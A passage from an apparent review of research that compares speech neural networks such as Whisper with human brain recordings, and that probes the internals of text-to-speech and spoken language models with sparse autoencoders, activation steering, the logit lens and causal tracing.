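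This is good evidence that the deeper layers contain information specific to a language. It is less clear whether the listeners' knowledge of the language matters, because the comparison paired each network with people who spoke its language. A network trained on English probably extracts more detail from English speech, and this detail might help to predict the responses of anyone who hears that speech, even if they don't know English. Researchers could check by using the English network to predict how Mandarin speakers respond to English. If it predicted their responses as well as those of English speakers, the gap would reflect what the network had learned rather than what the listeners knew. Millet and colleagues' results leave the same question open, because all their participants heard their native language.

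### Whisper, conversation and the surface of the brain

More recent work uses ordinary conversation instead of audiobooks. For *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis*, Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded about 100 hours of real conversations from patients with electrodes on the cortex. They took three sets of values from Whisper, covering the acoustics, the speech sounds and the words in context, and fitted a linear encoding model to each. Activity in language areas matched the word-level values best. Before a person said a word, brain activity matched the word-level values first and then the speech-level ones. When a person listened, the order was reversed.

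The study is unusual in covering speaking as well as listening, but Whisper does not plan utterances. When Whisper's values for a word predict brain activity before the speaker says the word, the brain already holds information about it. The speaker may not have arrived at the word through steps like Whisper's, which run in the opposite direction, from sound to words.

Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, asked whether a linear regression is too simple for such precise recordings. They trained a recurrent network, which can combine information from different moments, on public data from nine patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. It predicted brain activity better than linear regressions on the same layer of Whisper. In one group of four electrodes near the left primary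 auditory cortex, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.31.

Ciferri and colleagues take this as evidence of relationships that linear models capture only partly. They may be right, but some of the result may come from the recurrent network itself rather than from Whisper, as can happen with a complex probe. The researchers could test this by training the same recurrent network on a plain spectrogram or on an untrained Whisper, neither of which was among their main baselines.

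Ciferri and colleagues got their best results from the fourth of Whisper's six encoder layers. An earlier study of scalp recordings, by Anderson and colleagues, found that the last layer of the same version of Whisper was best. The amount of context may explain some of the difference. Ciferri and colleagues gave Whisper only 0.2 seconds of sound before each word, while the earlier study gave it up to 30 seconds, and later layers may need the longer context.

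### Dividing the match among known features

A good prediction does not show which information produced it. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) addressed this with the same podcast recordings and large versions of Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM. They also described the podcast with six sets of interpretable features, two for the acoustics and one each for whether anyone is speaking, the phonemes, the grammar and the meaning of the words. To describe meaning, they had the language model GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it involves a physical action.

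Suppose a network explains a share $R^2_N$ of the variance in brain activity, the features explain $R^2_F$, and a regression on both explains $R^2_{NF}$. The variance that the network and the features share is

$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_N + R^2_F - R^2_{NF}$$

For instance, if the network explains 10% of the variance, the features 9%, and both together 11%, they share 8%. The features then account for 80% of what the network explains, and only 2% of the variance is unique to the network.

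The features accounted for over 95% of the variance that the three networks explained in their earliest layers, and over 75% in their latest layers. Most of the match with the brain therefore involves properties that researchers already know how to describe. The six sets of features include grammar and meaning, so the match is not necessarily all acoustic. The variance that only the networks explained increased in deeper layers and larger networks, and was greatest in the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri.

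Adding the features to Whisper's best layer raised the average correlation from 0.073 to 0.085, while adding a layer from another network raised it only to 0.075. These averages are low because most of the electrodes were outside speech areas; the best electrodes reached about 0.7. So a single layer of a speech network lacks some fairly simple information that helps predict brain activity.

### Whether the match extends to words and meaning

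Researchers disagree about what speech networks have in common with the brain's language areas. In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) found no match beyond low-level features of speech. In *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates*, Anderson, Davis and Lalor (2024) found signs that Whisper already contains what a language model can add.

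| | Oota and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues | Shimizu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recording | fMRI, 6 people | Scalp electrodes (EEG), 19 people | Electrodes on the cortex, 9 people |
| Speech networks | wav2vec 2.0 (base), Whisper-small | Mainly Whisper-base | Large Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM |
| Test | Remove low-level features, then predict | Add GPT-2 to Whisper | Measure variance shared with word meaning alone |
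| Result | Chance level in language regions | No gain for Whisper's last two layers | About 40% in part of the inferior frontal gyrus |

Oota and colleagues removed low-level features from each layer's activity, using the kind of subtraction that Huo and Dunbar used for phonemes, and then tried to predict brain activity from what was left. A significant match remained in the early auditory cortex. In language regions the match fell to chance, including when the networks received up to 64 seconds of sound at a time. GPT-2 and two other networks trained on text kept most of their match in those regions, so the subtraction does not remove everything that could predict activity there.

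Anderson and colleagues used layers of Whisper, GPT-2, and both together to predict EEG recordings of people listening to an audiobook. Adding GPT-2 improved predictions from Whisper's earlier layers but not from its last two, the fifth and sixth. They infer that these two layers contain some of the same information about words as GPT-2.

Another of their experiments makes it unlikely that this match is purely acoustic. Twenty-seven people heard two audiobooks at once, one in each ear, and paid attention to only one. Whisper's later layers improved on a prediction from loudness alone for the attended book, but no layer did for the ignored one. Both books reached the listeners' ears, so a network that merely imitated the ear should have improved the predictions for both. However, the brain responded more weakly to the ignored book, which may have made an improvement harder to detect.

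The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. When adding GPT-2 to Whisper doesn't improve the prediction, Whisper can already predict everything in the recording that GPT-2 can. The information they share could include the meaning of words, but also their length, timing and sounds. Oota and colleagues found that low-level features explained nearly all of the text networks' match with the auditory cortex. In the EEG study, Whisper did best at electrodes that researchers usually associate with processing speech sounds. Some of the information that Whisper and GPT-2 share at those electrodes may therefore be fairly simple, though Whisper's early layers don't contain it.

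Oota and colleagues also define "low-level" features broadly, including phonemes and 858 possible pairs of neighbouring phonemes. Because these together largely identify a word, removing them probably removes much of the information about which words a person heard. Any information that remains would have to be closer to meaning. A network could therefore distinguish words, as Anderson and colleagues suggest, without sharing any detectable information about meaning with language regions.

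Both results have limits. Adding a GPT-2 measure of how unexpected each word was still improved the EEG prediction, so Whisper did not cover everything that a language model can contribute. The main results of Oota and colleagues average over two networks and all their layers, which could hide a match in only a few layers. With six participants, a two-sided version of their test can reach significance only if all six differ from chance in the same direction.

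Shimizu and colleagues measured meaning more directly. They identified the variance in cortical activity that only the features for meaning could explain, then measured how much of it a speech network could also explain. In a part of the inferior frontal gyrus, the network explained about 40% of this variance. The share increased with the size of the network and with the amount of preceding speech it received. The effect of preceding speech makes it less likely that an unmeasured acoustic property explains the result, since such properties usually depend on shorter stretches of sound.

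Shimizu and colleagues suggest that Oota and colleagues found nothing about meaning because they used intermediate layers of a small Whisper model, where Shimizu and colleagues also found very little. Model size could plausibly explain the difference between these two studies, but it cannot explain the conflict with Anderson and colleagues, whose main results came from Whisper-base, which is even smaller than Whisper-small. The differences between word forms and meanings, and between EEG and recordings from specific regions, explain that conflict better.

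Even large speech networks, at 40%, fail to predict much of the brain activity that the features for meaning can predict. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tried to narrow this gap by further training three speech networks on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They report that the networks' semantic understanding improved, which supports the idea that brain activity contains information the networks had not learned from sound. But if a network has been trained on brain recordings, a better match with the brain is no longer evidence that the two developed similar representations independently.

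### Shared information and shared steps

A high score on new recordings shows that a layer contains information related to activity at a brain site, in a form the regression can use. Guest and Martin call it a fallacy to infer from this that the network works as the brain does. Shimizu and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own results. For example, variance shared with phonemes does not show that the network computes phonemes, or that the brain represents them in the same form.

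The order of the layers is the closest these studies come to evidence about processing steps. Millet and colleagues found that the first transformer layers best predicted the auditory cortex and that deeper ones best predicted the superior temporal sulcus and inferior frontal gyrus. Tuckute and colleagues found a similar progression in most of their networks. But two systems can represent similar kinds of information in the same order while using different operations. Shimizu and colleagues found that Whisper's deeper layers lose fine acoustic detail and reflect longer stretches of sound, and areas beyond the primary auditory cortex also respond to longer stretches. Any system that builds words out of short sounds would probably show a similar progression.

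Li and colleagues examined attention, the operation in a transformer that determines how much each moment draws on every other moment. Layers whose attention followed the preceding phonemes and syllables more closely were better at predicting activity in the superior temporal gyrus. But this is a correlation across only 12 layers, and many other properties change with depth. Li and colleagues say they cannot claim that the cortex carries out any of these computations.

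Shimizu and colleagues propose disabling or steering parts of a network and measuring how the prediction changes. This would identify the parts that matter for the prediction, but the brain could still get the same information another way. A stricter test would use the network to choose what people hear. *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* describes a study in which GPT-based encoding models were accurate enough for researchers to select stimuli that increased or suppressed responses in language areas. If two speech networks predict cortical activity equally well but compute differently, researchers could search for recordings on which their predictions disagree and play those to listeners.

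## What happens inside large text-to-speech and spoken language models

Most of the experiments on speech generators described so far used networks with 100 input numbers and a small vocabulary. A current text-to-speech system can produce any sentence, and no part of its language model is dedicated to a single word, so it cannot be examined the way Šegedin and Beguš examined the first layer of their ciwGAN. Researchers first have to divide the model's internal activity into parts that might mean something, then change those parts and listen to the result.

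### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the version of CosyVoice 3 that researchers have studied most closely, each token has 896 values at every layer of the language model. A single value rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents far more than 896 properties and spreads each of them over many values. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, use a common version. For a token with activity $x$, it computes

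$$z = \text{Top}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here the $W$s are weights and the $b$s are constants. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\text{Top}_k$ keeps only the $k$ largest of the remaining values. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus an extra term that trains parts of the autoencoder that would otherwise never become active.

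Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. Its value is the feature's strength for that token, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the pattern the feature adds to the reconstruction. Suppose a layer has only two values per token, and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 times the first pattern plus 1.6 times the second. If $k$ is 1, the autoencoder has to use 2 times the third pattern instead. The limit therefore favours patterns that recur as a whole, and researchers hope these correspond to recognisable properties.

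The objective includes nothing about speech, so researchers still have to work out what each feature responds to. They usually collect the moments when a feature is most active and look for what those moments have in common. Because there are thousands of features, they use another AI model to do this.

### Text features and speech features in CosyVoice 3

Koriagin and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers of CosyVoice 3's language model, using about 250 million tokens. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active for any token. The language model's input is an instruction and the text to be spoken, followed by the speech tokens.

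For each feature, they found the 20 tokens on which it was most active. They called it an audio feature if at least 16 of those were speech tokens, a text feature if at most 4 were, and mixed otherwise.

| Layer | Text features | Audio features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input to the first layer) | 12.3% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 74.3% | 4.1% |
| 23 (last) | 83.1% | 14.3% | 2.6% |

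Mixed features were most common at layer 12, where they made up 47.3%. (The paper gives both 28 and 24 as the number of layers in this language model; 24 is correct.) Koriagin and colleagues conclude that the network combines text and sound in its early and middle layers, concentrates on sound from layer 16 to layer 20, and returns to a text-like form at the end.

Audio features make up a large share partly because the input contains more speech tokens than text tokens. Ten seconds of speech produce 250 speech tokens, but the corresponding text has perhaps 40, so a feature that activated at random would often count as an audio feature. The change between layers is more informative, especially that mixed features nearly disappear by layer 20.

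The return to text in the last layer is doubtful. Koriagin and colleagues mention that their sequences for this layer were much shorter than for the others and were mostly text. A transformer has the same number of positions at every layer, so the difference probably comes from how they saved the data. It would also be strange for a network to return to text just before it outputs a speech token.

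To label the features, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro the five strongest examples of each, as text, one-second clips or both, and asked for a one-sentence description. To test each label, Gemini then rated how well it fitted further examples of the feature and examples of unrelated ones. The score is the probability that an example of the feature gets a higher rating than an unrelated example, so 0.5 is chance. At layer 20, the average score was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed ones. These scores may be too high, because the same model wrote and checked the labels and could repeat its own mistakes.

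Some individual labels did much better. One text feature responds to four-digit years, and another to the word "British" in descriptions of a speaker's accent. One audio feature responds to the sound k, and a mixed feature responds to the word "middle", both written and spoken. The k feature suggests that the network has a common element for this sound across many words. The evidence for such an element in ciwGAN was only indirect. But Koriagin and colleagues did not test whether changing the k feature changes the k's in the generated speech.

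### Steering the voice

They did test three other features at layer 20. While the model generated speech tokens, they added a multiple $\alpha$ of a feature's typical strength to $z$ and put the resulting reconstruction back into the network. They averaged the results over 40 voices and 10 texts.

| Feature | Measure | No steering | Negative steering ($\alpha = -50$) | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
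| Laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | not given | 0.791 ($\alpha = 60$) |
| Speaker's gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.944 | 0.063 ($\alpha = 50$) |
| Speech rate | Duration of voiced sound | 3.96 s | 10.57 s | 2.75 s ($\alpha = 50$) |

The features clearly affect the voice, but these settings are about 50 times a feature's typical strength, so they raise the same doubt as setting Beguš's latent variable to −25. They show what a feature can do to the output, but not how much it contributes when the network produces laughter or slower speech without intervention. The autoencoder's reconstruction also captures only about 82% of the variation in this layer, so the intervention removes some of the original activity.

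A feature labelled "laughter" may also hold only part of the network's information about laughter. Koriagin and colleagues trained probes to distinguish recordings of laughter from neutral speech. At layer 20, a probe that used all the features scored 1.000, but the best single feature scored only 0.695. The network evidently spreads this information over several features, much as WaveGAN spread its control of s over several latent variables.

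Du and colleagues trained an autoencoder on another text-to-speech system, IndexTTS2. For each emotion, they selected the six features that were active more often in emotional speech than in neutral speech with the same words and voice. One of these features raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the voice louder, without a significant change in duration. It might be more accurate to call it a feature for a raised voice than for an emotion.

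The researchers also compared the chosen features with six random ones. An automatic measure of similarity to real angry speech gave them nearly the same score, 0.912 for the chosen features and 0.892 for the random ones. But twenty listeners rated emotional accuracy at 3.22 out of 5 for the chosen features and 1.82 for the random ones. A simpler method, which adds the average difference between emotional and neutral activity and needs no autoencoder, scored 3.10, so the autoencoder adds little control. Its main advantage is that it divides an emotion into parts that researchers can examine separately.

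Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, used the simpler method on three systems, including CosyVoice 2. They slowed down and sped up the same recordings and calculated the average difference in network activity between the slow and fast versions. A probe could distinguish slow from fast speech at almost every layer, but changing the activity altered the speech rate only when the change was made in layers near the middle. The distinction between information a network contains and information it uses therefore applies to large generators too.

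Unlike WaveGAN, which produces a whole sound at once, a text-to-speech language model uses each altered token as part of the input for the next, so the effects of an intervention can build up. When Verdini and colleagues added a fixed amount to the activity in Qwen3-TTS to slow its speech, 92% of the outputs never ended. When they instead held the activity at a chosen level, speech slowed from 3.54 to 2.14 words per second, and every output ended normally.

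### Spoken words that turn into text

A text-to-speech system receives text, so finding text inside it is unsurprising. Its task is closer to reading aloud than to conversation. Spoken language models are a better comparison with ordinary speakers because they can take in speech and continue it in speech. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) looked for text inside these models.

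The models studied were based on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, two language models originally trained on text. They were then trained further on sequences that switch between written words and speech tokens, sometimes mid-sentence. Each word appeared in only one of the two forms, and the models only had to predict the next token, so they never practised transcribing speech.

The main method was the logit lens, which decodes an earlier layer's output as if it came from the last layer. With speech as input, one Llama model favoured speech tokens in the first two or three layers, text tokens until about layer 25, and speech tokens again in the last few layers.

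To test whether this text matched the spoken words, Sternberg and colleagues used two more methods. One compared a layer's activity during a spoken word with that layer's average activity for written words, and the other was a linear probe. A word counted as found if it was among the ten best candidates in any layer at any moment while it was spoken.

| Word to find | Logit lens | Comparison with written words | Linear probe |
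|---|---|---|---|
| The word being spoken | 61.9% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
| The next word | 23.9% | 41.2% | 30.6% |

This criterion is generous because a typical word lasts six speech tokens and the model has 28 layers, which allows up to 1,680 candidates per word, though many will be the same. When only the best candidate at each point counted, the logit lens found 37.2% of the spoken words. Chance does not explain the result under the generous criterion, because unrelated words of similar frequency met it far less often, for example 14.8% of the time in the comparison with written words. The methods also worked on 2,100 recordings of natural speech.

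The effect depends strongly on training. These are the logit lens's results for models that Sternberg and colleagues trained themselves:

| Starting point | Training data | Spoken words found |
|---|---|---|
| Text-trained Llama | Speech, text and one-third mixed sequences | 48.8% |
| Text-trained Llama | Speech, text and five-sixths mixed sequences | 2.7% |
| Text-trained Llama | Speech and text, never mixed | 3.8% |
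| Random weights | Speech, text and one-third mixed sequences | 2.2% |

Not every speech network, therefore, develops the text-like form. However, the model trained from random weights is not quite a fair comparison, because it trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, far fewer than Llama had already learned from, and may not have learned enough about written language. The sharp drop at five-sixths is also unexplained, though Sternberg and colleagues suggest that the model may have encountered too little unmixed speech and text.

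### Whether the models need the text

Sternberg and colleagues point out that their methods show only that the text is readable, not that the model uses it. Models with more readable text also scored higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge (rank correlation 0.70), but better training could have improved both.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested whether models that take in speech and answer in text rely on an internal text version of the speech. He removed the directions in the models' activity that best predicted the words of the transcript, at nine layers at once. One model, Ultravox, fell from 82.9% accuracy to zero at sorting news stories into four topics. Removing the same number of random directions reduced its accuracy only to 78.9%. Billa concludes that the model needs its internal text.

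The collapse is too complete to support this conclusion. On a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%, accuracy also fell to zero, so the model had evidently stopped giving valid answers. Billa removed the directions while the model was writing its answer as well as while it was processing the speech, so he may have disabled its ability to write. Removing the directions only from the speech tokens would be a better test. The random control was also more harmful on other tasks, reducing Ultravox's accuracy in recognising emotions from 40.8% to 18.9%.

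His comparison of errors is more convincing. He paired the speech recogniser Whisper with the same language model that Ultravox uses. When both systems put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Ultravox's language model thus seems to process spoken input much as it would a transcript.

Some systems are explicitly designed to generate text along with speech. Moshi, a spoken dialogue system, predicts each word as text just before producing its sound. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) measured what such a text stream contributes by training otherwise similar models with and without it. They transcribed the generated speech and used another language model to measure its perplexity, or how unpredictable the words were. Perplexity was 182 for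 the model trained on speech alone and 53 for the one with text, where lower means more coherent. The frequencies of short sequences of speech sounds were about equally realistic in both.

A network can learn from speech alone how English sounds fit together, but it has much more trouble learning what to say. The models learned from about 10,000 hours of speech, which is more than most children hear in their first few years, so children must learn more efficiently from speech or rely on other information, such as what they see and what people want from them.

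### Recalling facts from speech

If the network converted spoken words into their written form internally, everything it had learned from text should also be available when the input is speech. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, tested this on SpiritLM, another model trained on mixed speech and text. The model completed statements such as "The capital of Italy is" in text, whether they were given in writing or as synthetic speech.

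Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model receives the normal statement, and the researchers save its internal activity.
2. They add noise to the subject ("Italy"), which makes the right answer less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the saved activity at one place in the network.

The effect of that place is

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one place restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

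Suppose noise reduces the probability of "Rome" from 0.60 to 0.10, and restoring one layer's activity at "Italy" raises it to 0.35. The effect is 0.25, which suggests that this layer is important for recalling the fact.

With written statements, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like the text model it was built on, with strong effects at the subject. With speech, the average effects across 754 statements were much smaller and more spread out, although the subject still had some influence. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism only partly carries over.

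Some of the difference may come from the method. A written name is often two or three tokens long, but the same name in speech spans many more, so restoring the activity at one of them repairs less of the damage. Restoring the whole spoken subject at once would make the comparison fairer. The synthetic speech was also imperfect. Whisper got 19% of its words wrong, partly because the statements contain many names.

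A real difference would still fit with Sternberg and colleagues' results. Text models start recalling a fact in fairly early layers, at the words that name its subject. A spoken word has to become recognisable first, and if this happens only in the middle layers, it may be too late for the layers that normally retrieve the fact. The two studies used different models, so this explanation needs testing in a single model.

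Speech models get far fewer facts right than text models do. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, asked models to complete factual statements and counted a statement as correct if any of five attempts contained the answer. A small text model completed 77.9% of the statements correctly. A speech model built on it, which predicts each word as text before saying it, completed 22.4%. Three models trained without any text alongside the speech completed between 0.6% and 5.5%, even though two of them had started from a text model. People show no comparable loss when a question is spoken instead of written.

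### The case for models trained on sound alone

Children learn to speak years before they can read, and many languages have no established writing system. A network that relies on text might therefore produce the same output as a human speaker through a different process. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) gives the same reason for doubting that text-based models fully capture how infants learn.

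De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema (2025), in *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, argue that linguists should prefer models trained on sound. Written text already divides speech into words and letters, so a text model does not have to learn this division, which is one of the main problems a child has to solve. Text also omits the intonation that shows whether "Do you like coffee or tea?" is a yes-or-no question or a choice between the two. Conversely, writing distinguishes homophones such as "sun" and "son", although *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) argues that English homophones do differ in pronunciation. De Heer Kloots and colleagues add that attaching speech tokens to a text model does not solve the problem, because the model still depends on text.

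They also argue that sound-based models have already shown that a network can learn phonemes and words without ready-made categories, a result that is important to linguists. Some useful training may not involve speech. In certain tests, networks trained on music or everyday sounds behaved more like people than networks trained on speech did.

A model trained on sound alone may still not be human-like. For example, wav2vec 2.0 fails to adjust for neighbouring Mandarin tones. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes the goal as identifying the minimum set of principles and conditions that leads to human-like learning, so a model does not have to copy a child in every respect. However, a model that has learned from billions of written words cannot be evidence that speech alone would have been enough.

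### Text or an abstract code for words

The opposing view is that the "text" inside a spoken language model is not writing. People recognise "cat" in any voice and in print, so they presumably represent the word in a form that is neither sound nor spelling. The middle layers of a spoken language model might contain something similar. Sternberg and colleagues mention a related proposal, the semantic hub, in which language models convert different languages and kinds of input into a shared form in their middle layers.

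On this view, the internal code looks like text because of how researchers read it. The logit lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a representation of the word "cat" will appear as the written token "cat", whatever form the representation takes. Some of the model's mistakes support this view. The lens returned "pack" partway through the spoken word "Pakistan" and "why" partway through "white", which match the sounds heard so far better than the spelling.

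Even models trained only on text represent more than spelling. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examined the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on sound, as in "an hour" but "a university". The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish words that begin with a vowel sound from those that begin with a consonant sound, using only words whose first letter matches the sound. In all three models tested, the classifier also got most of the exceptions right, so it could not have relied on the first letter alone.

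A similar conflict between spelling and sound could test the spoken models. The metal "lead" and the verb "lead" have the same spelling but different vowels, the same two vowels as in "bed" and "bead". If the middle layers encode spelling, their activity should be much more alike for the two spoken "leads" than for "bed" and "bead". If they encode words, the two pairs should differ by about the same amount. Researchers would need many such pairs, in sentences that make the meaning clear. They could then swap the activity for one "lead" into a sentence with the other and see whether the model's continuation changes.

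"Sun" and "son" would be less useful, because they differ both in spelling and as words. Intonation could provide another test, since "Do you like coffee or tea?" has two meanings depending on how it is said. If the activity from which researchers can read the words also distinguishes these meanings, it contains something that plain text does not. Finding the difference elsewhere in the network would not be enough, because information about tone may bypass the text. This presumably happens in the model that Chou and colleagues trained to predict text before speech, which continued in the emotional tone of a recording about as often as a model without text (57.7% and 55.9%).

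It would also help to look for such a code in a network trained without text. Sternberg and colleagues' comparison of training methods cannot show whether one exists, because it used only the logit lens, which would miss a code for words that was unconnected to written tokens. Huo and Dunbar found information about whole words in HuBERT, which is trained on sound alone, but HuBERT does not produce speech. If a speech-only generator developed a similar code and used it to choose its words, this would show that a network can acquire the code without written text.

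Whether a model matches human speech processing also depends on which people it is compared with. Spelling affects how literate adults process speech. They are quicker to notice that two spoken words rhyme when the spellings match, as in "pie" and "tie", than when they differ, as in "rye" and "tie". A spoken language model with a similar bias might resemble a literate adult in this respect but differ from a four-year-old who speaks fluently and cannot read.
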